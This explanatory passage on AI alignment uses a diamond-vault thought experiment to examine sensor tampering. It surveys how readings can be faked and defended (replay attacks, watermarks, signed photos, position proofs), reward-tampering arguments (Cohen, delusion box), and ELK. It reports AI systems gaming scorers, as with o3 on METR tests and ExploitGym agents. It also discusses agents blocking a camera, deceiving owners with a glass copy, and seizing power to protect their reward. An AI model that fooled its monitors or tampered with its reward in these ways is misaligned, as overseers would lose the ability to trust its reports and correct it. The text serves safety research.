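In 2010, the Stuxnet worm infected the computers that controlled centrifuges at a uranium enrichment plant in Iran and damaged the centrifuges. *Dynamic Watermarking* (Satchidanandan and Kumar, 2016) describes how the worm recorded twenty-one seconds of normal sensor readings and replayed them in a loop, so that no alarm went off and the people in the control room noticed nothing. This matches the vault's state s4, in which old footage plays while the pedestal is empty.

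Counting votes doesn't help if every reading is a recording. Yilin Mo and Bruno Sinopoli proposed a different defence, *physical watermarking*, which *Physical Authentication of Control Systems* (Mo, Weerakkody and Sinopoli, 2015) presents as a way to detect counterfeit sensor outputs. The controller adds a small random signal to its commands and checks that its effects appear in the readings. A recording contains the effects of an earlier signal, which won't match the current one.

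Suppose a controller tosses a coin every second and gives a heater slightly more power after each head. The next live temperature reading is then 0.1 degrees higher on average after heads than after tails, although random variation of about 0.5 degrees hides the effect of any single toss. After 2,500 tosses, or about 42 minutes, the controller can estimate the average difference to within roughly 0.02 degrees. It will find a difference of about 0.1 degrees if the readings are live, and close to zero if they are a recording.

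A stronger signal would reveal the recording sooner. If heads raised the temperature by 0.5 degrees, 100 tosses would be enough. But the heater would then be further from its ideal setting most of the time, so Liu, Yan and colleagues look for the best trade-off between detecting attacks and controlling the system well in *An On-line Design of Physical Watermarks* (2018).

Watermarking can work even when no sensor is honest. Satchidanandan and Kumar prove that, under suitable conditions, malicious sensors can stay undetected only if the distortion they add has an average power of zero, even if they all cooperate. This avoids the limit of one half because the controller has just sent a random signal to the plant, and so has information about the plant's present state that the sensors lack.

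However, the theorem concerns the distortion's average power over an unlimited time. An average of zero doesn't by itself exclude one brief distortion, which is all a thief needs. Satchidanandan and Kumar therefore also derive statistical tests that detect tampering within a time limit and keep false alarms at a chosen rate.

Active tests can rule out faking only if the random signal they inject stays secret from the faker and the devices that inject it are not compromised. Weerakkody, Ozel and colleagues show in *Active Detection for Exposing Intelligent Attacks in Control Systems* that passive monitoring can fail against an attacker who knows how the system works and has access to some of its channels, so they recommend active tests. But an attacker who sees the random signal as the controller sends it can calculate what genuine readings would look like and report those. *Detecting integrity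 attacks on control systems* points out that earlier designs for this signal, known as a watermark, assumed nobody would do this, and it proposes a more robust version for attackers who can see only some of the signals.

In the vault, the AI is the controller, so if it chooses or carries out the random signal, it knows what the readings should show. The owners would need a separate device, perhaps a lamp that flickers at random, that the AI can't control, and can't observe in time to add the flicker to a false picture. Even then, the flicker would show only that the picture is live, because the glass copy in state s3 would reflect it too.

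Surprise inspections use the same idea without any electronics. If there is a 1 in 30 chance each day that an inspector tests the diamond, a glass copy that has to stay in place for 90 days will escape inspection only about 5% of the time. That would deter a patient burglar, but it wouldn't protect against an AI that can cause irreversible harm in an afternoon. The owners would also still have to trust the inspector's report.

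### A tag inside the diamond

One proposal for the vault is to put a small security tag inside the diamond. The tag contains a cryptographic secret and draws its power from light. A laser keeps sending it new questions, and a high-speed camera records the answers. The owners can check that each answer depends on the secret, but the answers don't reveal it.

This kind of exchange is called a zero-knowledge proof of identity. In a simple version, the tag first commits to a scrambled form of its secret. The laser then asks one of two questions, chosen at random. A tag that has the secret can answer either question, but an impostor can prepare for only one and must guess which. An impostor therefore passes one round half the time, and twenty rounds in a row about once in a million attempts.

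To show false footage, an AI would now have to include the right answers. It couldn't get them from old footage, since the questions change. It might steal the diamond, extract the secret and connect it to a false video feed, but at a thousand frames per second it would have about a millisecond to finish before the next answer was due.

But the laser and camera check only the tag. Correct answers show that something with access to the secret is responding, and they are evidence of a diamond only if the tag can't be anywhere but in the diamond. A thief who could move the working tag into a glass copy without interrupting its answers would leave a vault that passes every test. A thief might also leave the tag in place and cut away most of the stone.

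The designers could make the tag destroy its secret if anyone disturbs it. The tag would then need a way to detect a disturbance, such as a wire that breaks or a circuit that senses a change in pressure. That detector is another sensor, and a careful enough thief could try to fool it. The tag still helps, because the thief must now defeat a tiny sealed device at very high speed, which may be far harder than making a convincing piece of glass.

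For anything more complicated than a diamond, it is less clear what to tag. Tagging each member of staff would show where the tags are, but not whether the staff are well or acting freely.

### Signed photographs

C2PA, a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, lets a camera attach a digital signature to each photograph. The camera signs with a secret key, and anyone can use the matching certificate to check that the key signed that exact image. If someone changes the image afterwards, the signature no longer matches. Nikon added this function to its Z6III in firmware version 2.00 to help people confirm that images are authentic.

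Much depends on the device, as a fault in Nikon's Z6 III camera shows. Photographer Adam Horshack found that the camera would sign a picture it hadn't taken. PetaPixel's *Nikon Suspends C2PA Functionality on the Z6 III Due to Authentication Issue* (2025) reports that he used the camera's multiple-exposure mode to combine signed and unsigned photos in one authenticated file. Nikon suspended its authenticity service on September 5, 2025, without describing the fault. Over the following weeks, Horshack got his camera to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying a plane, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025).

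Nikon then confirmed that it would revoke every certificate it had issued, as Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed* reports. But revocation protects only people whose software checks for it. Other verification sites continued to accept the false images, according to heise online's *Photo news*.

The signature correctly showed that this camera's key had signed the file, and no one had broken the cryptography. The mistake was to infer that the camera had taken the picture in the file. With a better design, the signature could prove that light forming this image had entered this camera.

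Even so, if someone puts a sharp enough print of the diamond in front of the lens, a flawless camera with a secure key will produce a valid signature. Signing protects the owners against altered files and, if the signature also covers the time, against replayed footage, but not against a staged scene.

### Proving where something is

A thief could also try to relay the laser's queries to a tag that is no longer in the vault. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, so if a reply comes back within 20 nanoseconds, whatever sent it was at most three metres away. A device can seem further away than it is by delaying its reply, but it can't seem nearer.

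A way to prove a location without relying on a secret inside the device would be useful. Suppose two verifiers stand at opposite ends of a street, with the vault between them. Each sends half a question, timed so that both halves reach the vault at exactly noon. A device in the vault combines the halves and immediately sends the answer to both verifiers. A single impostor elsewhere on the street would receive one half too late to answer both on time.

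Two impostors can fake the answer by standing 30 metres from the vault, one on each side, so that light from the vault takes 100 nanoseconds to reach them. The left impostor receives the left half of the question 100 nanoseconds before noon and sends a copy to the right impostor. The copy takes 200 nanoseconds to get there, so it arrives 100 nanoseconds after noon, exactly when a real answer from the vault would have passed the same spot. The right impostor already has the other half, so the answer reaches the right-hand verifier on time. The same exchange in the other direction gets an answer to the left-hand verifier on time.

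Nishanth Chandran and colleagues proved in 2009 that colluding parties can fake a position under any scheme in the standard classical model, where devices exchange ordinary messages and the honest device has no secret that the impostors lack. Adding verifiers or asking harder questions doesn't prevent this.

Chandran and colleagues also showed that verification can still be secure if the impostors can store only a limited amount of data. One verifier sends more random data than anyone can store or forward, and the other sends a short key that determines which parts matter. The data and the key reach the vault at the same time. The impostor on the first verifier's side sees the data before the key arrives, so he would have to store all of it. Quantum messages offer another defence because nobody can copy them, but impostors who share enough entangled particles can defeat that too.

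A tag with a secret also avoids the problem, because impostors who can't calculate the answers gain nothing from good timing. But the vault's AI may operate devices throughout the building, so it could easily use them as impostors on every side. The owners would be relying on the AI not having the secret, or on it having less memory than the limit they assume.

### Evidence that is easy to check

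Some evidence is hard to produce but easy to check. Suppose an AI's owners ask it for the two prime factors of a 600-digit number. Finding them may be beyond any existing computer, but a laptop can multiply them in an instant. If the product is right, the factors are right, regardless of how the AI found them or what its goals were. Formal mathematical proofs are similar, because a simple program can check them.

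For such tasks, some good readings can't be faked, provided that the owners trust the laptop. The result is itself the evidence, so an AI that produces convincing evidence has done the task. In the diamond case, a picture can be right in every detail even though the stone is missing.

Not every quick check is this good. The Fermat test, ARC's example discussed earlier, also shows how a check can seem sound for a long time. It tests whether n is prime by choosing a random number a smaller than n and finding the remainder when aⁿ is divided by n. If n is prime, the remainder is always a. Most numbers that aren't prime fail almost immediately.

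The number 561 equals 3 × 11 × 17, yet it passes the test for every a. Such numbers, called Carmichael numbers, pass because of a coincidence in their factors. Subtracting 1 from 3, 11 and 17 gives 2, 10 and 16, which all divide 560. Repeating the test with a different a doesn't help, just as a second camera doesn't help against a perfect glass copy.

The Rabin–Miller test identifies 561 as composite by checking an intermediate step. For a = 2, the calculation passes through 2¹⁴⁰, which leaves a remainder of 67 when divided by 561. The square of 67 is 4,489, which leaves a remainder of 1. If 561 were prime, 1 and 560 would be the only remainders whose squares leave a remainder of 1, so 561 is not prime. ARC points out that people had the Fermat test for many years before they had a reliable one, and that nobody knows an automatic way to get from the first to the second.

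Owners can trust a quick check if they have a proof that it never gives false positives, or know a limit on how often it does. A long record of correct results isn't enough, especially against a powerful search for exceptions.

These results refute the claim that every reading can be faked, but not Yudkowsky's wider claim that every reading is compatible with disaster. Correct factors can arrive even if the staff have been poisoned, because checking the factors by multiplication gives no information about the staff. Refuting the wider claim would require an easily checked certificate that people are safe, and no one has proposed one.

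### Christiano's case for hardening the sensors

Paul Christiano, who founded ARC, considers a less exact approach in its post on distinguishing mechanisms. Owners would only need to make tampering harder than the task they want done, not impossible. In the earlier calculation, this means making f, the fraction of plans that fake the readings, small compared with h, the fraction that do the job. Owners would install many redundant sensors, study how each could fail and pay people to attack them.

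People could also use AI to defend the sensors. Christiano thinks this changes the contest that matters from one between people and a powerful system to one between systems that plan with predictors nobody can interpret and all the other AI that people can use. Friendly systems could also build agents to protect the sensors, much as a hostile plan might involve building one to attack them.

The owners also have an easier job than detecting every attack as it happens. Before they accept a plan, they only need to decide whether a particular set of recorded actions and observations *might* be the result of tampering. They can be very strict and reject anything odd that an honest plan could have avoided. This would rule out some honest plans, but many owners would gladly accept that.

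The owners could ask the AI itself to help find weak points in the sensors. With ten sensors, they could tell it to find the simplest actions that make nine agree and one disagree. Either the odd one out or the other nine are now wrong, so the owners know the AI has fooled at least one sensor and can study how. They fix the weakness and ask again. But if the AI stops finding weaknesses, the owners can't tell whether it is unable to fool the sensors or is holding back.

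Christiano has two main worries about relying on hardened sensors. The first concerns what counts as a reading. Suppose ten excellent cameras film a robbery at noon. At midnight, the AI takes over the data centre and replaces the footage with pictures of a diamond. If the AI's predictor learned to predict the files in the data centre, it will predict a diamond, and the plan will look good even though the cameras recorded the robbery accurately.

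The owners may have meant the predictor to forecast what the cameras capture at noon, not what the files contain. But during training the files always matched what the cameras had captured, so the training data fit both meanings equally well. Which one the predictor learned depends on how it generalises. If it learned to forecast the files, any successful takeover is perfect sensor tampering, because whoever wins can erase all the evidence. Christiano expects even deeper ambiguities in practice.

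Most of the other guarantees have the same weakness. Some computer has to count the votes, compare the readings with the secret signal and check the signatures, and whoever controls that computer can decide the result. Keeping copies in many places would help, but safety would depend on whether a takeover could reach all of them.

His second worry is that a world kept safe only by the balance of physical power would be unstable, because one mistaken assumption or outside shock could let the tampering succeed. He calls this worry vague and accepts that careful study of the actual risks might remove it. Banks have lived with the threat of theft for centuries, but AI differs from an ordinary thief because it would be running the systems it might tamper with and would become more capable every year.

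The speed of light won't change as AI improves, and a correct proof will stay correct. Other barriers to faking can weaken, because a more capable system may get access to more sensors, discover a secret that people thought was safe, or find a faster way to do a calculation. An owner who relies on the system lacking one of these needs a reason to think it still does, and needs to keep checking.

| What the faker must lack | What the owners can then rely on | What breaks the guarantee |
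|---|---|---|
| Control of half or more of the viewpoints | The majority report of each reward is true | A staged scene or shared bias that fools most viewpoints |
| Control of half or more of the sensors that would react | The controller can work out the true state | A wrong model of the system, or one weak point that many sensors share |
| Knowledge of the random signal | Replayed readings will show | Seeing the signal in time to imitate it, or controlling the device that sends it |
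| The tag's secret | Something with the secret is answering | Moving the tag away from the diamond |
| The camera's signing key | The image hasn't changed since the camera signed it | A faulty camera, or a picture in front of the lens |
| Accomplices, or enough memory to help them | The device is where it seems to be | Colluding devices that can store and forward the whole question |
| A way to produce valid evidence without doing the task | The task is done | A check with unknown false positives |

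## Giving a system goals about things rather than readings

Votes, watermarks and tags make readings harder to fake for a system that would fake them if it could. Designers could instead try to build a system that would gain nothing by faking them. If the goal of the AI in the vault were for the diamond to be on its pedestal, a false picture of the diamond would not help it achieve that goal.

An *environmental goal* is about the thing that normally causes a reading, whereas a *sensory goal* can be satisfied by the reading alone. Arbital's *Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data*, a web page that Yudkowsky wrote in 2016, explains the difference with strawberries. A teacher shows an AI various objects and tells it which ones are strawberries, but the AI receives only a pattern of webcam pixels for each object. If it learns that "strawberry" means a certain pattern of pixels, it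 can achieve its goal by putting a picture in front of the webcam, but if it learns that the word means the kind of object that caused the pixels, it has to get a strawberry.

The page proposes a small-scale test. Someone would have to exhibit an algorithm that:

- (a) has a causal model of its environment,
- (b) can learn concepts at any level of that model, including the level of sense data,
- (c) can learn a goal and pursue it,
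- (d) could fool its own senses or make fake versions of objects, and
- (e) pursues only the environmental goal, even when it has the option of fooling itself.

Condition (d) excludes most everyday evidence. A program that sorts photographs of fruit can't put anything in front of a camera, so it behaves the same whether it has learned about fruit or about pixels.

### Why the labels fit the button better

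In Arbital's *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*, one person puts objects on a pedestal and a second person presses a button when she sees a strawberry. The designers want the AI to learn about the strawberry, but the labels record only button presses. "Things from strawberry farms", "things this woman takes for strawberries" and "whatever gets the button pressed" may all fit the labels equally well. Once the AI can make its own objects, it might produce a convincing plastic strawberry, or a small robot that runs over and presses the button.

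The labels can even favour the wrong concept. Suppose the woman slips on a banana peel and accidentally labels a scarf as a strawberry. A theory of what gets the button pressed can explain that label by including the banana peel, but a theory of what strawberries are can't. Arbital concludes that for a sufficiently intelligent learner, the concept that best fits the labels will always be the one about the button.

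How soon this matters depends on what the learner already knows. Suppose 10 of 1,000 labels are mistakes. A learner could keep the concept "strawberry" and memorise the ten exceptions, which takes about 78 bits. A model of the woman's mind and movements would take far more, so a learner that prefers simple explanations should keep "strawberry". But if it already has a good model of people for other purposes, it may need only a few extra bits to refer to that model. Its preferred explanation could then switch from strawberries to button presses as it becomes more capable, long after its designers tested it.

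The AI can't settle the matter by experiment either. If it makes a plastic strawberry to find out whether that counts, the woman presses the button, and the result supports the wrong concept. Arbital suggests that the AI could instead describe the possible meanings to its designers and ask which they intended. Designers could also make it copy the approved examples closely, for instance by buying the same brand of strawberry from the same supermarket. Or they could limit the complexity of the strawberry concept, though a capable learner might hide a model of the woman inside an elaborate description of the fruit.

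### A number on a box

Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne made a related argument about reward in their 2022 paper "Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward". Cohen explains it in the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. He imagines a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number from 0 to 1. The number is always right, so the designers can't have chosen a bad measure. A camera films the box, and a computer reads the number from the image and gives it to a reinforcement learning agent as its reward.

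Two hypotheses correctly predict every reward the agent has received so far: that its reward is the number on the box, and that its reward is the number the camera reads. By Bayes' theorem, the agent's history therefore doesn't change their relative probabilities.

The agent can test the two hypotheses by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The computer passes on whatever the camera sees, so the agent receives the number on the paper as its reward. That refutes the box hypothesis, and from then on the agent tries to control what the camera sees. In a version from the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, the agent gets reward when its camera detects a smile, so it glues a photograph of a smiling person over the lens.

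The designers might try to prevent this by holding up the paper themselves during training and pressing a button to tell the agent that the reward doesn't count. But a revised camera hypothesis, "the number the camera sees, unless someone is pressing the button", again fits everything the agent has observed. Cohen thinks enough such complications might make the camera hypothesis too elaborate for the agent to consider, and he would like someone to investigate.

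The full argument has six assumptions, which in plain words are:

1. The agent thinks of hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as people do.
2. It plans rationally when it is uncertain, and tests its hypotheses when the information is worth the cost.
3. It doesn't start with an overwhelming bias towards the box hypothesis.
4. The test is cheap.
5. An agent with a wide enough choice of actions could gain enough power to protect its reward from people.
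6. A sufficiently advanced agent would beat people in that contest if winning is possible.

An example with invented numbers shows how assumptions 2, 3 and 4 work together. Suppose honest work earns the agent 0.6 a day. A day spent on the test earns nothing if the box hypothesis is right, but if the camera hypothesis is right, the agent can earn 1 on that day and every day after. An agent that assigns the camera hypothesis 1% probability should run the test if it cares about at least the next 149 days. At a probability of one in a billion, it would have to care about the next 4 million years.

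So the argument fails for an agent that plans only a few days ahead, and for one that is nearly certain of the box hypothesis from the start. Cohen gives a chess program as an example of the second kind. "I get reward for winning" is far simpler than a theory about a planet, a computer and a simulated game of chess, and it is hard to see how the program could test that theory by playing chess. But an agent that works in the physical world has to understand cameras and computers anyway, so the camera hypothesis adds little complexity to its model of the world.

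Yudkowsky's argument needs a reason for the search to favour fakes that harm people, and Assumptions 5 and 6 supply it. People would take down a photograph taped to the lens, so an agent that wants high reward for as long as possible gains by making sure that nobody can. The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, a short account by the paper's authors, adds asteroids and cosmic rays to the threats to the camera. The agent could always use more energy to protect its camera, and people need some of that energy to grow food.

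This depends on the agent never deciding that its reward is safe enough. Cohen's agent would act to cut the risk of losing its reward from one in a million to one in ten million, because its goal includes no penalty for effort. An agent that was heavily penalized for effort, or cared little about the distant future, might stop at the photograph. Cohen doubts that a moderately capable agent would behave this way, since people would shut it down as soon as it did anything that looked bad.

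### Agents with a delusion box

In 2011, Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau asked which kinds of agent would fake their own readings if they could do it easily. They began with AIXI, Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, which considers every environment that a computer could simulate and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares such an agent to someone playing a video game, who sees only the screen, acts only through the controller, and can't reach into the machine to change the picture. Ring and Orseau let their agents change what they saw by giving them a *delusion box*, which can replace the readings from the environment with any others the agent chooses.

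| Agent | What it seeks | Does it use the delusion box? |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | High reward | Yes, to show itself the highest reward |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that meet a fixed goal | Yes, to show itself those observations |
| Prediction-seeking | Observations that it can predict | Yes, to make them perfectly predictable |
| Knowledge-seeking | Information about the environment | No, because it would learn nothing new |

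Giving the goal-seeking agent a goal instead of a reward didn't help, because its designers had defined the goal in terms of observations. The knowledge-seeking agent keeps its sensors accurate, but only because its goal is to learn, so it has no reason to protect a diamond or the people it studies.

Bill Hibbard replied in 2012 with *model-based utility functions*. His agent uses its readings to infer a model of the environment, then judges how good things are from the state of that model. In the vault, this agent would predict that playing old footage changes the picture but leaves the pedestal empty, so it would assign no value to doing so.

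To give a system a goal about a diamond rather than about sensor readings, the designers have to say which part of its learned model represents the diamond. Hibbard proposed giving the agent a description to match against the model, and accepted that the description would rest on assumptions about the environment. *Half-baked idea*, a forum post on environmental goals, raises the possibility that this ignores the main problem.

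The post proposes its own method for the matching step. An AI watches animals in a room through a camera and notes their movement and size. It then looks for a model of the world that contains things with those properties. The pixels on the camera's screen also move like animals, so the AI might mistake them for the animals. The author therefore suggests choosing the model that contains the *most* such things, because the world has many animals that never appear on camera. But without some limit on complexity, the AI could invent a model with any number of animals. One commenter objects that the AI might also find the properties in atoms or individual cells, and that the method leaves too much work to the people who specify the properties.

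Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward tampering problems and solutions in reinforcement learning*, use causal influence diagrams to identify which designs give an agent a reason to tamper with its reward. They distinguish tampering with the reward function, the program that computes the reward, from tampering with its inputs. In the vault, the AI could replace the model that rates footage with one that gives all footage full marks, or it could feed the existing model old footage.

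Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, describe *current-RF optimization*, a defence against the first kind. The agent evaluates every plan with its current reward function. If a plan would replace that function with one that gives higher rewards and leave the pedestal empty, the plan scores badly because the current function gives a low score to an empty pedestal.

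Old footage would still earn a high rating, because the present function rates footage and the old footage looks good. To remove the incentive to use it, the reward must depend on what the agent believes about the room. Designers can reward a belief about the diamond only if they can find that belief in the model, which is Hibbard's difficulty again. The diagrams show that the incentive disappears if designers find the belief, but they don't show how to find it.

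### Values that refer to things in a person's head

Even a perfect view inside the AI's model might not be enough to give it goals about the right things. People's values concern things in their own picture of the world, such as friends, trees and diamonds. People infer these things rather than observe them directly, so in statistical terms the things are latent variables in a human model. An AI's model may have no matching variables, a difficulty that the researcher John Wentworth named the *pointers problem* in 2020.

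Wentworth gives the example of someone who cares about the happiness of ghosts. They don't just want to believe that the ghosts are happy, so changing their beliefs wouldn't give them what they want. But there are no ghosts, so nothing in an accurate model of the world corresponds to what they care about. Strawberries are an easier case, but we still have to ask what corresponds to them when an AI describes the world in terms of molecules, or in concepts that people don't have. For example, somebody has to decide whether a strawberry that a machine assembles from molecules is still a strawberry.

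*Embedded Agency* uses the term *ontological crisis* for the discovery that the basic concepts a goal relies on don't match the real world. People cope with mild versions of this. For example, they went on caring about water after chemists found out what it was made of. But nobody has a general rule for translating the old goal into the new concepts, and designers would need one if the AI's model of the world kept improving after they had set its goal.

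Asking people to rate possible outcomes doesn't avoid the problem. Wentworth imagines an AI that shows someone pictures from two worlds, one of which has a genocide in a distant country. Unless the pictures show the genocide, the person will rate the two worlds about equally. If the pictures show it and the person objects, the AI may learn only that the person prefers not to see genocide.

### People care about real things

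Every human brain is in the AI's position, since it receives only nerve signals and its own internal rewards shape what it learns. Yet a father whose daughter is ill wants her to get better, and would refuse a pill that merely made him believe she had. So learning from sense data and reward can produce goals about things in the world, not only about sensations.

Alex Turner and Quintin Pope made this objection in 2022 in "Humans provide an untapped wealth of evidence about alignment". In billions of brains, some process reliably turns sense data and reward into concern for real people and objects. Genes can't do this alone, because they can't describe a father's particular daughter or specify which of his brain cells will come to represent her. Much of the process must happen through learning during his lifetime, and researchers could study how.

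They also question the habit of starting from an imaginary AI that maximises the number of diamonds in the world. According to the opening summary read out on the LessWrong Curated Podcast (2022), this research direction has intuitive appeal, but they want evidence that it is connected to the real problem before anyone pursues it.

Turner's "Reward is not the optimization target", also from 2022, challenges the idea that a trained system will want reward at all. During training, reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and those may have nothing to do with reward itself. A cleaning robot that gets a reward for each can it puts in a bin may develop a strong tendency to pick up cans. By the time it understands that it has a reward counter, it may care about cans and not the counter. One of the hosts of Hear This Idea compares this to a breeder who picks the best of ten dogs in each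 litter, so that the dogs come to do the task well without ever learning that anyone was selecting them.

The box argument assumes that the agent treats its reward as evidence about what it should want. The number on the paper refutes the box hypothesis only for such an agent. An agent that already cared about the box would regard the paper as a false reading, just as the father would regard the pill.

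Cohen answers that an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games has to discover what counts as success in each, so it must treat some observation, such as the score, as information about its goal. It can then interfere with that observation. He also finds it implausible that a system could get far more reward than any person without trying to. He describes an agent that just wants to win at chess as having an enormous bias towards the box hypothesis, and asks how designers would ensure that bias outside chess.

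The video game argument is convincing for systems that keep learning their task from feedback while they work. It is weaker for systems that developers train once and then use without any reward. Cohen replies that such a system would be of limited use for some jobs. He adds that a chatbot might treat users' praise as the measure of success and then try to control what its microphone picks up. That is possible, but Turner argues that training may equally produce a chatbot that cares about the user's problem.

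### By accident or by design

Yudkowsky accepts that people's goals are partly about their environments rather than sensor readings. But he says in MIRI's edition of his essay that this came about by accident, and that nobody knows how to make it happen on purpose.

Yudkowsky even agrees that reward needn't become a system's goal. In point 16, he observes that evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, yet people don't explicitly pursue that aim. This gives Turner hope that a system can care about something better than its reward, but Yudkowsky concludes that designers can't control what the system cares about. He expects the worse result because, he argues in point 21, failed predictions correct a false belief, but nothing corrects a goal that happens to fit the training cases and goes wrong elsewhere.

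Part of the dispute is over which learning process resembles the training of an AI. Pope points out in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that in most species, what an animal has learned is lost when it dies, so only genes carry information to the next generation. That makes evolution a poor comparison for training that adjusts a single system continuously, and learning within a lifetime a better one. Cohen instead argues that evolution has been too slow to adapt people to sperm banks, which are recent, but that a training algorithm with a good model of the world could simulate such situations in advance and correct the system for them.

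Calling it an "accident" understates the human evidence, because something that happens in nearly every child must have a mechanism that someone could discover. But the evidence has limits. People can't easily rewire their own reward circuits, and they often take an easy substitute when one is available, as with drugs and artificial sweeteners. They also differ widely in how much they care about strangers or animals. A defender of the objection can answer that the principles of bird flight work for aircraft that lift a ton, even though no bird can. That is a good reason to study the mechanism, but Yudkowsky's claim that there is no known method stands until somebody understands the mechanism well enough to reproduce it in a machine.

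Some of DeepMind's alignment researchers took a similar view in 2022. *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* collects anonymous comments from eight of them on each of Yudkowsky's points. Only two comments concern point 19. One person agreed, apart from an objection from shard theory, Turner and Pope's account of how reward builds up values that aren't about reward. The other answered "unclear", accepting that there is no principled way to point a system at things in its environment. But this person saw no great examples of failure either, and thought high confidence in failure wasn't justified.

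The team agreed more readily with point 18, that no reward signal is a reliable guide to whether an AI did what people wanted. They were divided over point 17, that nobody can reliably put a chosen property inside a system or check that it is there. Several thought better tools for reading a model's internals might change that. The document also describes a flaw in the exercise. People often agreed with a statement but not with how much danger it implied, and the ratings didn't separate the two.

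### What trained systems seem to pursue

Since 2022, researchers have seen many more systems fake their scores, but a faked score doesn't show what goal the system had. OpenAI's o3 cheated on METR's tests although it received no reward for its results. This is evidence against the idea that it was literally pursuing reward, and fits Turner's account of a habit left over from training. But the habit was aimed at the scorer rather than the user's task, which o3 could describe well.

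The agents that OpenAI ran on ExploitGym in July 2026 are harder to classify. They already had flags that would probably have satisfied the scorer, yet they spent days trying to get past a check they only imagined. An agent with the simple sensory goal of producing the right flag would have stopped. Their behaviour looks more like pursuit of Arbital's concept of whatever gets the button pressed. That goal is about something in the environment, though not what the designers intended.

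Trained systems can also acquire goals that are neither the reward nor what the designers intended. In an example from Hear This Idea, a video game character is rewarded for reaching a star that is always on the right side of the screen during training. It may learn to go right, and keep doing so when the star is on the left. Cohen expects a more capable agent to consider both possibilities, that the reward comes from reaching the star or from going right, and to test them, as long as it still receives rewards.

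*MONA* (2025) uses a small simulated world that shows why giving a system a goal about things in the world doesn't by itself make it honest. An agent on a grid, typically four squares by four, gets a reward of 1 for each box it pushes into a hole. The designers want only one box in the hole, so their own scoring adds 1 for the first box and subtracts 1 for each further box. A camera monitors the hole and ends the episode when it detects a box going in. But the agent can block the camera's view with a box, then push all the boxes into the hole.

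With two boxes, the honest plan gives the agent a reward of 1 and scores 1 on the designers' own measure. Blocking the camera gives it a reward of 2 and scores 0. Because the reward depends on actual boxes in the hole, an agent that cared only about getting boxes into the hole would have as much reason to block the camera as one that cared about reward. The paper's training method leaves the agent's goal unchanged but rewards each step only for its immediate result and an overseer's approval, so moving a box in front of the camera gains nothing from the boxes that go in later. In this simulation, the approval came from a policy that the researchers had computed from the designers' own scoring, which real overseers wouldn't have.

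The vault's owners would face the same difficulty with an AI that truly cared about the diamond, because it might fool them even though it had no reason to fool itself. If it calculated that the diamond would be safer buried under a mountain, and that the owners would object, it could move it there and leave a glass copy on the pedestal for the camera to film.

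## Finding out whether a model knows its sensors were fooled

An AI that plans to leave a glass copy on the pedestal has to predict what the camera will show afterwards. To get this right, its predictor must take the copy into account, and it may also represent the theft. The footage wouldn't reveal the theft, but the predictor's internal calculations might. The owners would then have evidence besides the readings and could use it before the AI carried out the plan.

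With eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), Christiano and colleagues hope to train a model to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" truthfully, whatever the picture shows. The question is about an object in a room, so nobody has to decide what the AI wants or whether it is lying. People could reject a plan because of a single "no", even if nobody understood how the tampering worked.

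### Two reporters with the same training score

The predictor first works out what is going on in the vault and then produces the video. Christiano and colleagues add a second output, the *reporter*, which uses the results of that first stage to answer questions.

To train the reporter, the owners need questions whose answers they know. They could let a weak AI run the vault, so that people can follow everything it does from the video and the list of actions. The weak AI may sometimes tamper with the camera, but too clumsily to fool anyone. People label these cases, the reporter learns to match their labels, and the owners hope it will still answer correctly when a stronger AI proposes plans that nobody can follow.

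To show how this could fail, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the people both reason with Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of variables with arrows showing which depend on which. The predictor's network might have a variable for what is at each point in space. A person's network might have one variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country".

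One possible reporter, the *direct translator*, finds the diamond among the predictor's points and converts its position into the matching value in the person's network. Another, the *human simulator*, uses only the actions and the video, works out what a person who saw them would conclude, and gives that answer.

| What happens | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? | Could people label it correctly? |
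|---|---|---|---|
| A weak AI locks the door and the burglar gives up | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A weak AI tapes a crooked photograph over the lens and the burglar takes the diamond | No | No | Yes |
| A strong AI leaves a glass copy that nobody could spot | No | Yes | No |

The two reporters differ only in the last case, which the owners can't use for training because they would label it wrongly. Both therefore get the same training score, and the data doesn't determine which one the owners get. If people mislabel some cases, the human simulator scores better because it reproduces their mistakes. Arbital's strawberry labels favoured the button over the strawberry for the same reason.

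Christiano and colleagues accept that real models don't reason with tidy networks. But they want a training method that works in the worst case, so they treat the problem as a game in which a "builder" proposes a method and a "breaker" describes a possible world where it fails. That world doesn't have to be likely. A counterexample therefore shows that the method isn't guaranteed to work, though it might still work on most models that people build.

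### A robber with a very fast screen

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for better methods. According to its *ELK prize results*, ARC received 197 proposals and gave out $274,000, including 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000. To win, a proposal had to survive every counterexample ARC had already published. ARC then described new counterexamples to the winning approaches.

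One winner, Sam Marks, proposed that the reporter's answers should be continuous, meaning they shouldn't change much when the world changes slightly. Suppose a robber steals the diamond while raising a screen in front of the camera, and the screen shows a film of the room with the diamond in it. The screen takes a second to go up on the first attempt, and half as long on each attempt as on the one before. The camera catches the screen moving in the first nine attempts. In the tenth, the screen goes up between two frames, and the video looks normal.

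The ninth attempt takes about four thousandths of a second and the tenth about two, so almost the same thing happens in the room both times. The direct translator answers all ten times that the diamond is gone. The human simulator gives that answer nine times and then abruptly switches. A penalty for abrupt changes should therefore favour the direct translator.

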